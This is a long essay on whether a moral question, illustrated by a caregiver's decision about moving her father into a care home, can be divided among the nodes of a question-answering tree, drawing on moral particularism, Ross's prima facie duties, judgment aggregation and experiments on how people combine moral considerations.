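Considerations might multiply instead of adding. Suppose the root asks four questions and receives answers on a scale from 0 to 10.

| | First sub-answer | Second sub-answer | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep him at home | How solemn was the promise? 9 | How freely did she give it? 2 | 11 | 18 |
| Move him | How badly do Mara and her son need relief? 5 | How likely is a move to bring it? 5 | 10 | 25 |

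Adding the sub-answers gives 11 to 10 for keeping him at home, while multiplying them gives 25 to 18 for the move. Multiplying seems more sensible here. If Mara had had no choice at all about promising, the sum would still give the promise 9 points for solemnity, but the product would give it none. Similarly, a desperate need for relief is no reason for a move that would not provide any. A real root would probably receive sentences instead of scores, but it would still have to treat "she had hardly any choice" as reducing the force of the promise, rather than as one more small point.

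The four nodes can still work separately, and the only mistake is adding their answers at the root. So Kagan's argument is an objection to that step, but not yet to dividing the question.

Brown shows that a different division can make the parts add up again. His example is a view he takes from Kant, that happiness makes things better when a virtuous person has it and worse when a vicious person does. No single value for happiness fits both cases. But Brown can divide "virtuous and happy" into "virtuous" and "happy if virtuous", and "vicious and happy" into "vicious" and "happy if vicious". "Happy if virtuous" can then have a positive value and "happy if vicious" a negative one, so the sums match Kant's view. A root could similarly build conditions into its subquestions.

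This always or almost always works, and Brown concludes that additivity of this kind hardly constrains what people can value. The drawback for a designer is that Brown's scheme has exactly as many of the smallest parts as there are complete cases to evaluate. If every consideration can change the effect of every other, a root that requires answers that add up may need as many conditional values as there are entries in a list of every possible case and its verdict.

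### How many interactions can a tree handle?

If a case is described by ten features, each present or absent, an additive rule needs 10 weights, one for each feature. Ten features form 45 pairs, so a rule that lets any two features interact needs up to 45 more numbers. If any combination of features can have its own effect, the rule needs a table with 2¹⁰ = 1,024 rows, one for each possible case.

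A tree judging Mara's case needs only her row, not the other 1,023, so what matters is how much of that row each node needs. If the force of each consideration depends on at most k others, each node needs only k + 1 considerations, however long the case is. A short paragraph of context would be enough if k is 2 or 3, but if k is 9, every node needs the whole case.

One reader can easily consider ten features together, but some cases are too long for one reader. A case with 200 relevant features has 19,900 pairs. Ought's imaginary tree would have a million people three levels down, so it could assign each pair to a separate node. There are 1,313,400 groups of three, which is already too many for that level. A table of every combination would need 2²⁰⁰ rows, which no one could compile. So if most interactions involve two or three considerations, a tree can find them with some effort. If they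 typically involve twenty, the tree can't check every possible group, and a node that judges one consideration needs a large part of the case.

Dancy thinks people can cope with this variety. He compares what an experienced moral judge knows about cruelty with what a competent speaker knows about the word "and". The word usually joins two things, but it works differently in "two and two make four" and "the smoke rose higher and higher", and speakers cope without a core meaning that covers all the uses. The judge knows a range of differences that cruelty can make, and is ready for others. If cruelty mattered in an earlier case, she can say that it might well matter in this one, but not that it must. A node with that kind of knowledge could start with the pairs most likely to interact, and would not have to try every pair. Experiments are needed to find out how many interactions there are in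 the moral judgments people actually make.

### Putting the conditions into the question

Suppose again that Mara's father refused an operation until she promised, and that she mentions this on page 2. The root could ask the bare subquestion "How strong is the promise?" The node would probably answer that it is strong, since Mara made it to her own father about something he dreaded. This answer assumes that he asked for the promise fairly, but the node might not mention the assumption, and the root would read only "strong".

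The root question could instead be "How strong is the promise, given that her father refused an operation until she made it?" The added clause might change the node's answer to "Mara owes him a serious effort to avoid a home, but she had too little choice for the promise to bind her whatever happens." But writing this question requires knowing about the operation and suspecting that it affected the promise.

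A node can also return the conditions with its answer. A node that has read nothing about Mara except that she promised might reply, "Strong, unless he forced or tricked her into it, or has since released her from it." This list comes from general knowledge of promises, which every node has if the person it copies has it. The root can then ask another node to look for each condition in Mara's pages, and that node will find the operation. This is an advantage over writing the conditions into the question, because the root doesn't need to have noticed the important fact in advance.

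The disadvantage is that the conditions may have conditions of their own. If Mara repeated the promise a year later, when nothing depended on it, the operation may no longer matter. Pekka Väyrynen, in *Moral Generalism and Moral Particularism* (2023), mentions such considerations, which can stop something from counting as a disabler. A careful node would list them too, and each would need another check. If there is always one more condition, the node can never finish its list and has to stop when its budget runs out. Philosophers who believe in moral principles have argued that the list ends, or that nobody needs to complete it.

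### Do the conditions run out?

Some of these philosophers reject holism outright because they think Dancy's examples describe reasons incompletely. Brad Hooker, Joseph Raz and Roger Crisp hold that what Dancy calls reasons, enablers and disablers are all parts of a larger, "whole" reason. In Väyrynen's example of a promise to fix your bike, the full reason for fixing it would be that I made an uncoerced and informed promise, that fixing it is morally permissible, and so on. A reason that includes its conditions can be the same reason in every case.

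Dancy replies that this reason keeps growing, with no obvious place to stop, and ends up as a guarantee that it contains a reason, rather than a reason itself. McKeever and Ridge also note the worry that if reasons are such large collections of facts, the same reason will seldom occur twice.

In *Particularism and Moral Theory* (2002), a pair of papers by Cullity and Holton, Garrett Cullity observes that the two sides can agree about when a person has a reason and disagree only about what the reason is. If so, a designer can leave the dispute unsettled. A node that lacks information about the operation cannot determine how far Mara is bound, whether the absence of pressure is part of her reason or a condition on it. Hooker's doubts about Dancy's distinction therefore don't make the bare subquestion answerable.

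Cullity also grants that it would be odd to say you are going to the pub because you would "non-sadistically" enjoy it. People leave normal conditions unstated, and nodes will too unless the root asks for them.

McKeever and Ridge argue that holism, even if true, is compatible with principles, because a principle can include the conditions under which a consideration counts as a reason. They think Kant held such a principle, on which someone's happiness counts in favour of an act if the happiness and the way of getting it are consistent with the moral law, and otherwise does not count. Dancy answers that it would be a "cosmic accident" if reasons varied with context and still fit a set of principles. This objection is less of a problem for a tree of subquestions than for moral theory, because a node can use a reliable pattern even if nothing deep explains it.

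McKeever and Ridge also think there must be a finite number of conditions. As with noticing, their reason is that people with limited minds could not keep track of endlessly many. Mark Schroeder thinks this assumes too much about how far practical wisdom extends, and Väyrynen says someone still has to explain why the limits of human knowledge should limit the complexity of moral facts.

Väyrynen's point is a good objection to the argument as a defence of moral principles, but a much weaker one when the argument is used to defend a tree. A tree only has to match J(x), the verdict of a wise person who has read the whole case, and her mind is limited too. If moral facts have conditions that no human could take in, she will also miss them. But this doesn't show that a node can write down what she knows. As Tsu says about noticing, a wise person may respond to whatever is in front of her without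 having a list.

Väyrynen describes two forms of principle with conditions. An unhedged principle lists every condition. For example, a promise is always a reason to do what you promised, provided that it was informed and uncoerced, it requires nothing impermissible, the other person has not cancelled it, and so on until the list is complete. A hedged principle leaves the list open, as in "in suitable conditions, lying is wrong". Unless someone explains which conditions are suitable, this comes close to "lying is wrong except when it isn't".

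One way to explain the exceptions is to say why the feature matters. Väyrynen's example is inequality, which, when it is bad, may be bad because it is unfair. That would also explain exceptions such as inequality that results from the free choices of those who have less.

A similar explanation would be very useful to a node. Suppose promises bind because they let people rely on commitments that others have freely made. A node given this explanation can infer that a refused operation weakens the promise, even if no list of exceptions mentions operations. It can also infer why it might matter that her father turned down a place in sheltered housing. One sentence replaces a long list and fits easily into the context that a root passes down. But philosophers disagree about why promises bind, and a root with the wrong explanation would mislead every node that received it.

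### No single list for every case

Richard Holton takes a position in between, which he calls principled particularism. He agrees with McKeever and Ridge that holism by itself does not exclude principles, and he illustrates this with a compost heap. Adding something alkaline is good for the worms if the heap is too acidic, but bad for them if it is already alkaline. A few principles that mention both the material and the state of the heap are enough to cover these cases. Particularists can rule out a complete set of moral principles only if they also claim that there are infinitely many considerations.

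Holton accepts something like that claim. He thinks no finite set of principles gives the right moral verdict in every possible case, but each right verdict follows from some finite set of principles and the non-moral facts. He compares this with arithmetic. Kurt Gödel proved that no single finite set of axioms yields all the truths of arithmetic, but this leaves open the possibility that each truth can be proved from some finite set.

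Each of Holton's moral arguments includes a premise he calls "That's it", meaning that no further fact and principle override the ones in the argument. For example, the premises "this is a killing", "if something is a killing, and that's it, you shouldn't do it" and "that's it" together imply that you shouldn't do this. If the killing was in self-defence, the reasoning is still valid, but "that's it" is false, so the argument does not establish its conclusion.

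If Holton is right, some finite set of subquestions would be enough for each family's case, including Mara's, but no single list would work for all of them. Roots should therefore write their own subquestions and treat any checklist as a starting point. Mara's root has to find the right verdict, and Holton expects principles to help little with this, since nobody knows beforehand which set to begin with. He thinks their main use is to justify a verdict.

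The root also needs some assurance that "that's it" is true of the whole case. No node can confirm this from its own portion, but a single node can refute it. For example, a node that reads page 2 and reports the operation shows that "she promised" left something out. The root can therefore test the claim by sending nodes to look for anything that would change the answer, and it may reasonably grow more confident as they find nothing. It will never be certain, but Holton thinks that nobody who makes a moral argument should be certain.

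The second premise of the holist argument, that a node which sees a consideration alone cannot tell how much it counts, seems right. Whatever we call the father's refusal to have the operation, it changes what Mara owes him, and a node that isn't told about it will probably give the wrong answer. But designers can send context down the tree with each consideration. So holism rules out context-free subquestions but doesn't by itself rule out dividing the question. To rule that out, a holist would have to show that in hard cases the force of each consideration depends on so much of the rest of the case that no short description is enough.

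Dancy's examples do not show this. Each depends on one further fact, such as the drug or the torture, and a root could pass that fact to a node in a single clause. But philosophers choose examples that readers can grasp quickly, so theirs may be simpler than most cases. When Mara's father refused the operation, he may have been bullying her, or he may just have been terrified and wanted to be sure of her. Which it was might depend on how they had treated each other for forty years. A root could write "he was frightened" in its question to the f1 node, but somebody would have to understand those forty years to know that it was true.

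## Can the final weighing be divided?

Suppose the f1 node has information about the operation, the f2 node has information about the respite week, and a wise person would accept every answer that Mara's five nodes return. The promise and her brother's wishes still count in favour of keeping her father at home, while his comfort, her own exhaustion and her son's schooling count in favour of moving him. The root still has to decide which side outweighs the other.

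*The Right and the Good* (Ross, 1930) gives the classic account of such conflicts. Ross thought people have several basic duties and suggested seven, without claiming the list was complete.

| Duty | What it rests on | Where it might arise for Mara |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | A promise, explicit or implied | Her promise about care homes |
| Reparation | A wrong one has done | Her son's missed schooling, if she is to blame for it |
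| Gratitude | What others have done for one | Her upbringing |
| Justice | A mismatch between people's happiness and what they deserve | The burden on her compared with her brother's |
| Beneficence | The chance to make others better off | Her father's comfort and her son's future |
| Self-improvement | The chance to improve one's own character or understanding | Probably nowhere |
| Non-maleficence | The wrong of injuring others | The distress a move might cause |

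As a checklist, this would add to the root's five subquestions, none of which covers what Mara owes her father for bringing her up. But Ross found it hard to say whether people have a duty to pursue their own happiness, and noted that they aren't usually aware of one, so a root that worked only from his list could leave out f3, about what Mara is losing through the caring.

Ross called these prima facie duties. Keeping a promise is a prima facie duty because it would be your duty if it had no other morally significant feature, such as leaving a child without help. One element of an act is enough to make it a prima facie duty, but whether it is your duty all things considered depends on the act's whole nature. Ross compares this with judging a poem, where nobody deduces the beauty of the whole from its particular beauties and defects.

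Ross's account partly fits a tree of subquestions. If one element is enough to establish a prima facie duty, a node given only that element can identify the duty. The overall verdict depends on all the elements together, so it has to be reached at the root, and Ross gives no general rule for comparing how stringent the duties are. He grants that duties of promise-keeping, reparation and gratitude carry a good deal of weight, but beyond that he quotes Aristotle: "The decision rests with perception."

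Ross therefore more or less accepts the holist's claim that this last step is a judgment on the whole case. But he does not support the further claim that partial answers are too little to base that judgment on, because he thinks people are more likely to do their duty if they reflect on what makes each possible act prima facie right or wrong. A tree of subquestions can supply material for that reflection.

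He also thinks that an outweighed duty still matters. Someone who rightly breaks a promise feels compunction and has to make it up to the other person somehow. So if the root's answer is that Mara may move her father, the f1 node's answer is still useful. The root's answer could add that she owes him frequent visits, or a say in choosing the home.

### Passing the weighing down

The root might try to delegate the weighing too. Suppose it asks a node, "Does a promise to a parent outweigh a child's schooling?" and sends nothing about Mara. If the node says yes, its answer has to hold for every family with the same conflict, so it amounts to a principle that ranks the two duties. With enough answers like this, the root would not need to judge. Berker (2007), in *Particular Reasons*, explains that philosophers like Ross reject such rules because the rules and the basic duties would together make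 up a single master principle, and these philosophers deny that there is one.

More likely, the node will answer that it depends on other facts. The root then has to send those facts, and Ross thinks people should not dismiss any element of an act as irrelevant without considering it. A node that receives all of them is judging the whole case, so the root has passed on the question without dividing it. If that node passes the weighing to another, the same problem recurs until a node either states a general principle or judges the whole case.

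This regress shows that a tree needs weighing unless it has a master principle. A utilitarian would happily have nodes estimate pleasures and pains for the root to add up. Others can look for answers between a master principle and unguided weighing. Ross himself says that promise-keeping normally comes before benevolence, except when the good at stake is very great and the promise "comparatively trivial". A node could return that advice without knowing anything about Mara, and the root could ask another node how much good the move would do.

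But "comparatively trivial" means trivial compared with that good, so whoever applies the exception still has to weigh the two against each other. The advice reduces the root's task from comparing five things to comparing two, but the remaining comparison was the hard part for Mara, because her promise and her son's needs are both serious.

### Can everything vary at once?

Berker mainly asks how much variation a theory of reasons can accommodate. He describes the three-level framework that most talk of reasons assumes. The underlying level consists of plain facts, for example that Mara made a promise and that her father was calm for a week. The contributory level consists of the reasons these facts give her, each with a direction and a weight. The overall level is the rightness or wrongness of each thing she could do.

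A tree that splits a question into considerations follows the same three levels. The nodes below the root go from facts to reasons, and the root goes from reasons to a verdict. At the root, g corresponds to Berker's combinatorial function, which takes all the reasons in a situation and gives the verdict.

Utilitarians keep both links between the levels fixed. They think pleasure always counts in favour of an act, in proportion to its amount, and the totals determine what is right. Ross thinks that breaking a promise always counts against an act, but with a weight that varies. Particularists such as Dancy hold that whether a feature counts for or against an act can vary too, a view called the holism of reasons. On Berker's reading, they also deny that any finite formula could express the combinatorial function.

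He argues that these two claims together leave the word "reason" without a clear meaning. The claim that Mara's promise is a reason to keep her father at home might mean that the promise would settle the matter if nothing else were relevant. But a situation in which only the promise is relevant is the same for every family, so anything that passed this test once would be a reason everywhere, and holism would be false. The claim might instead mean that keeping him at home would be less right if she had not promised. For a holist, though, removing the promise may change the force of everything else, so the comparison doesn't isolate what the promise contributed.

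Perhaps it means that the promise helps to make keeping him at home right. Berker thinks this makes sense only if a reason for an act always pushes the verdict towards the act, and a reason against it always pushes the other way. Adding up reasons meets this condition, and so do many other formulas. But suppose the case for moving him were r₁² + r₂, where r₁ is the force of the promise and negative numbers count against the move. A promise with a force of −3 would then add 9 points in favour of the move. Particularists who think that nobody can write down the formula have little basis for ruling out that it behaves like this. They may answer that a reason simply counts in favour of an act, whether or not it makes the act right, but Berker thinks this means much the same thing and has the same problem anyway.

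If he is right, defenders of trees can answer the most sweeping form of the objection, which holds that the force of each consideration and the way considerations combine both vary without pattern. A holist who holds both views can't explain what a node gets wrong when it reports that the promise is "strong", because it is no longer clear what the strength of a promise would be. To keep talking about reasons, the holist has to accept some order in one of the two links. Order in the lower link would let nodes answer with little context, and order in the upper link would give the root a pattern to follow when combining considerations.

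The order may be slight, however. Even knowing that relief for Mara's son can only count in favour of the move, the root may be unable to tell whether it outweighs the promise. Berker also suggests that particularists could hold that the plain facts of the whole situation, rather than reasons, determine the verdict directly, in a way nobody can codify. "How binding is the promise?" might then have no true answer for a node to return. A tree could still gather facts, such as whether her father was calmer, but the root would have to judge from the facts themselves.

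That would be a more serious objection to splitting by considerations than anything in Dancy's examples. But particularists would also lose those examples, which are about how reasons behave, and Berker suspects that nobody could establish such a view even if it were true.

### Rules the root could follow

If the upper link has some order, a designer may want the root to follow a rule. The simplest rule is a weighted sum, a kind of formula that in some fields predicts better than experts do. For example, each node could return a score from −10 to 10, with positive scores favouring the move. The root would then multiply each score by a weight for how much that consideration matters and add the results.

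| | Score | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| f1: the promise | −8 | 5 | −40 |
| f2: her father's welfare | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| f3: the cost to Mara | 6 | 2 | 12 |
| f4: her son | 5 | 4 | 20 |
| f5: her brother's insistence | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Total | | | 1 |

The total is just above zero, so Mara may move her father. If the f2 node had counted one calm week for slightly less and returned 1 instead of 2, the total would have been −4 and the verdict would have reversed. Raising the weight of the promise from 5 to 5.2 also reverses the verdict by lowering the total to −0.6, and nobody could say why 5 was a better weight than 5.2. If every score could be off by one point, the total could be off by as much as 17, the sum of the weights. So the root should rely on the verdict only if the total is above 17 or below −17.

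Even a wise reader finds close cases hard to decide, and Ross says that people who face a real conflict of duties take a moral risk whatever they do. The root would do more harm by returning a bare "yes", because distillation would then train a model to give a confident answer to a question that the tree had barely settled.

A weighted sum can accommodate Ross's best-known example about promises, though the example may look like an argument against adding. Suppose that keeping a promise to one person would produce 1,000 units of good, while breaking it would produce 1,001 units for someone else. Ross thinks you should keep it, and that only a much greater difference would justify breaking it. A sum gives this result if the promise has a value of its own, say 200 units. Ross himself describes right acts as those with the greatest balance of prima facie rightness over prima facie wrongness.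 But he denies that any general rule supplies the 200. Somebody has to judge how much this promise is worth in this case, so a weighted sum still requires judgment to set the weights.

Under strict priority, the root ranks the considerations without weighting them, and the highest-ranked one that distinguishes between the options determines the verdict. Ross attributes a rule of this kind to Kant, for whom duties such as keeping promises never give way to duties such as relieving distress. With the promise ranked first, Mara would have to keep her father at home however badly her son was doing. Ross replies that someone who has promised to meet a friend for a trivial purpose may break the promise to prevent a serious accident. Small changes in the scores make no difference under strict priority, but the verdict could reverse if the top consideration turned out not to apply, for example if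 the f1 node's answer was that the refused operation cancelled the promise.

Comparing considerations two at a time seems to suit a tree better, since each node needs only two of them, but it doesn't show how they add up. In the table, the promise (40 points) outweighs her son's needs (20), the cost to Mara (12) and her father's welfare (10) one at a time. A root given only these results might answer that she should keep the promise, even though the other three considerations total 42.

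The root could compare options in pairs instead. Suppose that Mara's father could also live with her brother, which would require nothing of her, and that the options rank as follows on three considerations.

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| The promise | Mara's home | Brother's house | Care home |
| Her father's comfort | Care home | Mara's home | Brother's house |
| Relief for Mara and her son | Brother's house | Care home | Mara's home |

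Mara's home beats her brother's house on two of the three considerations, her brother's house beats the care home on two, and the care home beats Mara's home on two. Condorcet discovered in the eighteenth century that majority votes can form a cycle like this. The root would find no option that beats both of the others. If it compared two options and then compared the winner with the third, its verdict would depend on which pair it compared first.

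### Learning a rule from verdicts

Designers can also have a program learn the rule with the help of ethicists, as Anderson and Anderson (2014) describe in *GenEth*. One example is whether a car should take over from its driver. An ethicist scores both options on five duties: preventing collisions, staying in lane, respecting the driver's autonomy, keeping to the speed limit and preventing harm to people. If the driver keeps drifting out of lane on a clear road, taking over scores two points higher on staying in lane and two points lower on respecting autonomy, and it is the ethically preferable action.

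The program starts with a rule that accepts every answer and tightens it until the rule excludes all the wrong ones. When tightening would also exclude a right answer, the program adds an alternative clause. Six driving cases produced five clauses. One favours whichever option keeps better to the speed limit, unless that option is much worse at preventing harm, so the car leaves the driver alone if he is speeding to a hospital.

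If two cases have the same scores but opposite verdicts, the program detects a contradiction, and the ethicist has to find a feature that distinguishes them or use a finer scale. A check like this would be useful for families like Mara's. If ethicists gave different verdicts on two families with identical scores, somebody would have to look for the difference and might discover the operation.

Five ethicists each answered 28 questions from four domains, and agreed with the program on 123 of their 140 answers (88%). This figure overstates the agreement, because 60% of the questions came from the training cases and one of the ethicists worked on the project. The other four agreed with the program on 95 of 112 answers (85%). The most contested domain, which was also the one most like Mara's case, was whether a health worker should try again to change the mind of a patient who has refused treatment.

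The rule is based on so few cases that it has gaps. Suppose swerving out of lane would prevent a crash that would injure someone. One clause favours the option that better prevents collisions, and another favours the option that better keeps the car in lane, whatever else happens. The rule therefore ranks swerving and crashing equally. Anderson and Anderson expect further cases to refine it.

They chose this form of rule partly because they had proved in earlier work that linear weights could not capture the relationships between duties. But in the six driving cases, linear weights of 1, 2, 1, 1 and 2 for the five duties, in the order above, give the right verdict every time. These weights also favour the swerve if it does two points better on collisions and on harm and two points worse on lane-keeping. Six verdicts were therefore too few to determine which kind of rule was correct.

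A learned rule is a general answer to how to weigh duties, but nobody has to state it beforehand. It doesn't avoid the regress, because the ethicists had to judge whole cases, though simplified ones, to supply the verdicts. Somebody also has to score each duty in every new case, and the new cases must not be too different from the old ones. Anderson, Anderson and Armen trained an earlier medical program, MedEthEx, on four cases, and its rule covered the rest of the 18 possible combinations of three duties. Mara's five scores, each a whole number from −10 to 10, have 4,084,101 possible combinations.

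### When copies disagree

A designer might handle close calls by asking several copies of the root and taking the majority answer. This works for a single yes-or-no question but can go wrong when questions are connected. List and Pettit (2001) analyse this problem, known as the discursive dilemma, in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*. In the standard example, three judges decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. They all accept that he is liable if and only if there was a valid contract and he broke it.

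| | Was the contract valid? | Did he break it? | Is he liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge is consistent, but the majority positions conflict, because most of the judges think the contract was valid, most think the defendant broke it, and most think he isn't liable. *Judgment Aggregation* (Grossi and Pigozzi 2012) explains that List and Pettit made the example more general by treating the legal doctrine as a further question for the judges to vote on. The majority then accepts the doctrine and both premises but rejects the conclusion that follows from them.

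The same thing could happen with Mara. Suppose she may move her father if and only if he would do at least as well in a home and the promise wouldn't bind her in that case. One copy of the root accepts both premises. Another thinks the promise wouldn't bind her if he would do as well there, but isn't convinced that he would. The third thinks he would do as well but that the promise binds her anyway. Mara may move her father if the designer takes a majority on each premise, but not if the designer takes a majority of the three verdicts.

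List and Pettit proved that replacing majority voting with a cleverer procedure will not remove the problem. On connected questions like these, no procedure can do all of the following:

- accept any combination of consistent judgments from the people taking part
- give everyone an equal say
- settle every question by the same rule, using only the votes on that question
- always return complete and consistent answers

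Mongin (2018) writes in *Judgment Aggregation* that other theorems soon superseded theirs. A tree can avoid the problem by treating the questions differently, putting each premise to a vote and leaving a single root to draw the conclusion.

Voting on the premises gives better verdicts in some cases and worse ones in others. Suppose three copies each judge each premise correctly 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. If both premises are true, voting on the premises gives the right verdict 61% of the time, compared with 49% for voting on verdicts. If both are false, voting on the premises is right 95% of the time, compared with 98%. So when the copies vote on the premises, they are much less likely to wrongly forbid Mara to move her father, but slightly more likely to wrongly allow it.

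Unless chance plays a part, three identical copies given the same question and context will give the same answers, so they can't produce the dilemma. But chance might well play a part, because a language model that picks its words partly at random can answer differently each time, and so can a person on a different day. If each copy independently says yes to each premise 70% of the time, the pattern in the table will turn up in about 13% of votes among three copies. At 95%, it will turn up in about 1%.

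Differences in context can produce it without any randomness. Suppose one copy has read all of Mara's pages and accepts both premises. A second has read about the operation but not the respite week, so it thinks the promise would give way but sees no evidence that her father would do well in a home. A third has read about the respite week but not the operation, so it thinks he would do well there but that the promise still binds her. Their answers match those of the three judges, and the two copies with missing pages outvote the one that has read everything. The designer should give them the missing pages instead of counting votes. They should then agree, because they are copies of the same person, whereas three judges with different views of the law might still disagree after reading the same file.

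The dilemma also requires a shared rule that determines the verdict from the premises, as the legal doctrine does. If Ross is right, no such rule determines a verdict from the five sub-answers about Mara. Three copies of the root could then accept the same five answers and still disagree about whether she may move her father, without any of them contradicting itself.

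## Do people and language models add up moral considerations?

Psychologists have measured how people combine moral considerations since at least the 1970s, and researchers now run similar experiments on language models. The results describe how people and models judge, which may not be how they should. If people let one bad deed outweigh two good ones, we can't tell from their ratings whether they are being wise or biased.

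Such results still bear on Mara's tree, which has to match J(x), the verdict of a wise person who has read the whole case. If good judges don't add considerations up, a root that does will sometimes give a different verdict. However, most participants were ordinary members of the public, and they read each description whole. The studies can therefore show which rules for g match people's verdicts, but not whether separate nodes could supply the answers g needs.

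### Good deeds and bad deeds

Averaging is a close alternative to adding. Suppose negative scores count against moving Mara's father, and the promise scores −8 while her brother's insistence scores −1. Adding gives −9, so her brother's insistence slightly strengthens the case for keeping her father at home. Averaging gives −4.5, so his insistence weakens that case, because it is a weaker reason than the promise.

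In *Morality Judgments* (Birnbaum, 1972), people rated the overall morality of pairs of objectionable behaviours. Their ratings depended on how far apart the two acts were in badness, as well as on their average. If people had added the two scores, or averaged them with fixed and equal weights, two acts that score −5 each would be as bad as a pair that scores −2 and −8. A model that included the difference between the acts explained more than half of the variance that additive models left unexplained. *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?* (Zhang, Chen et al., 2026) summarises this research as finding that the worse act had more influence on the judgment. For example, if the worse act counts twice as much as the other, −2 and −8 average −6 instead of −5.

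Good deeds do not easily make up for bad ones either. Zhang and colleagues report that Riskey and Birnbaum (1974) asked people to judge how commendable or reprehensible someone was, given a set of things that person had done. The worst deed influenced the judgment most, and good deeds compensated only partly. Johnson and Ahn (2021) found that a larger good act offset little more than a smaller one. Landy and Perry (2024) found that averaging describes well how people judge someone's character from several traits.

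Other researchers also found averaging, sometimes with weights that shift. In Hommers's *Moral algebra*, an averaging rule describes how people, including children as young as four, judge someone who has done harm and then made recompense. In Forsyth's *Individual Differences in Information Integration During Moral Judgment* (1985), people judged someone who kept or broke a moral norm, with mildly or extremely good or bad results. Averaging with unequal weights fitted the more idealistic participants. They gave less credit for keeping the norm when the result was extremely bad, so the result in effect changed how much the norm counted.

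The verdict of a root that averages would depend on how many subquestions were asked. Each extra node that returned a weak reason for keeping Mara's father at home would reduce the promise's effect on the verdict. A root that adds doesn't have this problem, but it will count the same reason twice if two nodes return it in different words.

### Agents, deeds and consequences

*Deciphering moral intuition* (Dubljević, Sattler and Racine, 2018) tested the idea that people judge a situation by the agent's character, the deed and the consequences. In its main story, a man steps on a bloody needle and a doctor tells him he may have syphilis. Depending on the version, the man has been loyal to his wife or cheating on her, and he tells her what the doctor said or lies. Two weeks later, either he turns out to be healthy or he is ill and his wife has the first symptoms. Participants rated how morally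 acceptable his conduct was, from 1 to 10.

In the first experiment, 525 people each rated all eight versions. Telling the truth raised the rating by 4.4 points, loyalty by 1.9 and a good outcome by 0.5. In the second, 786 people each rated only one version, and the effects were 4.2, 2.1 and 1.2. Adding the three effects explained 47% of the variance in the second experiment. Letting the factors interact raised this to 51%, which looks like a small improvement.

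But some of the errors are large, even though the improvement is small. The published coefficients from the second experiment give these ratings for the versions in which the man and his wife fall ill.

| The man | Average rating | Rating if the effects simply added |
|---|---|---|
| Cheated and lied | 1.9 | 1.1 |
| Was loyal but lied | 1.9 | 3.2 |
| Cheated but told the truth | 4.7 | 5.3 |
| Was loyal and told the truth | 8.1 | 7.3 |

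Loyalty added 3.4 points for a man who told the truth and almost nothing for a man who lied. Some participants in an earlier pretest explained that if he lies about this, he may have been loyal only because he never had the chance to cheat. So the lie, much like one of Dancy's disablers, removes the credit for loyalty instead of outweighing it.

The rating scale may exaggerate the effect, because the liars already have ratings near the bottom, which leaves little room for differences. Mellers, Richards and Birnbaum (1992) discuss a similar explanation for patterns in how people form impressions of others, and report that proper tests count against it.

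People who rated all eight versions judged more additively. In the first experiment, when the outcome was bad, loyalty added 2.3 points for a truthful man and still added 1.0 for a liar. Seeing the versions side by side may have encouraged participants to give each factor a fixed value, as in the contrast arguments that Kagan criticized.

Participants in the second experiment also read about a martial arts instructor on a hijacked plane. He wants either to protect the passengers or to keep some stolen jewels, he either calms the hijacker or cripples him, and everyone on board either lives or dies. Here the outcome mattered most (2.9 points), followed by the deed (1.5) and the motive (0.5). This is unsurprising, since five lives are now at stake.

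More surprisingly, the interaction between agent and deed changed direction between the two stories. In the first, the husband's loyalty counted only if he had done the right thing, but in the second, when the passengers died, a good motive added 0.9 points if the instructor had crippled the hijacker and nothing if he had calmed him. A root that learned from the first story that good character adds to the credit for a good deed would misjudge the second.

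### Fifteen million decisions about a car

The Moral Machine is a website where visitors decide whom a driverless car should kill when it can't avoid killing someone. It has collected roughly 40 million decisions. In *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019) analysed 15,226,477 decisions in which an empty car had to hit one of two groups of pedestrians. Each group was drawn from 20 types of character, such as a girl, a male executive, a criminal or a cat, and could be crossing legally, illegally or with no signal.

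Their additive model gives each type of character a value and adds up the values on each side. It then subtracts one penalty from a side if the car has to swerve to save it, and another if the pedestrians on that side are crossing illegally. If the totals are v(left) and v(right), the model's predicted chance that someone saves the left side is

e^v(left) / (e^v(left) + e^v(right))

This is 50% when the totals are equal and approaches 100% as the left side's total increasingly exceeds the right's. The model has only 22 numbers to estimate. For comparison, the researchers trained a neural network with more than 3,000, which could combine the same information in almost any way. They then improved the additive model in stages and tested each version on dilemmas not used to fit it.

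| Model | Decisions predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| The two penalties only | 63.0% |
| Character values only | 71.9% |
| Values and penalties | 75.6% |
| With six kinds of contrast, such as humans against animals | 76.0% |
| With further contrasts, such as doctors against other people | 76.4% |
| With pairs of conditions | 76.4% |
| With groups of three conditions | 76.8% |
| Neural network | 76.8% |

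Random guessing would be right half the time, so simple addition achieves over 95% of the network's improvement over chance. The network's advantage also appears only in large samples. *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling* (2019), an earlier paper by the same researchers, used about 12.5 million of the decisions and found that the network began to outperform the additive models at around 100,000 decisions. A psychologist with a few hundred participants would have had no reason to suspect that addition was wrong.

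Some of the additive model's errors were serious. In one dilemma, the car is heading for a pregnant woman who is crossing illegally, and can swerve to hit a cat that is crossing legally. About 78% of people saved the woman, but the model predicted 41%, because its penalties for swerving and for crossing illegally added up to more than the difference in value between a pregnant woman and a cat. People seem to have followed a rule that humans come before animals, regardless of who is crossing legally. If so, crossing illegally counts against a pedestrian only when the alternative is another person.

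Agrawal and colleagues found such errors by comparing the additive model with the network instead of with the raw votes, because the largest gaps between the model and the votes were often flukes. In one dilemma, 99.4% of 649 people apparently chose to kill four humans to save a dog and three cats, while between 11% and 26% did so in 44 similar dilemmas. The network had learned from all of them, so its prediction for the first dilemma was more believable than the vote. The researchers grouped the remaining disagreements by hand, stated what each group had in common, and added that to the model as a new feature.

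Some of the new features needed exceptions. People favored humans over animals much less strongly when the human was a criminal. They were more lenient toward children who crossed illegally, but this leniency was weaker when an adult was with the children. An additive model can't represent this, because adding the same adult to both sides changes both totals equally. The researchers tested these patterns on about 2,000 new participants. When the alternative was a dog, people saved a criminal between 11% and 28% less often than they saved other humans. For the children, three of the four predicted effects appeared, and in seven of the eight cases where no effect was predicted, none appeared.

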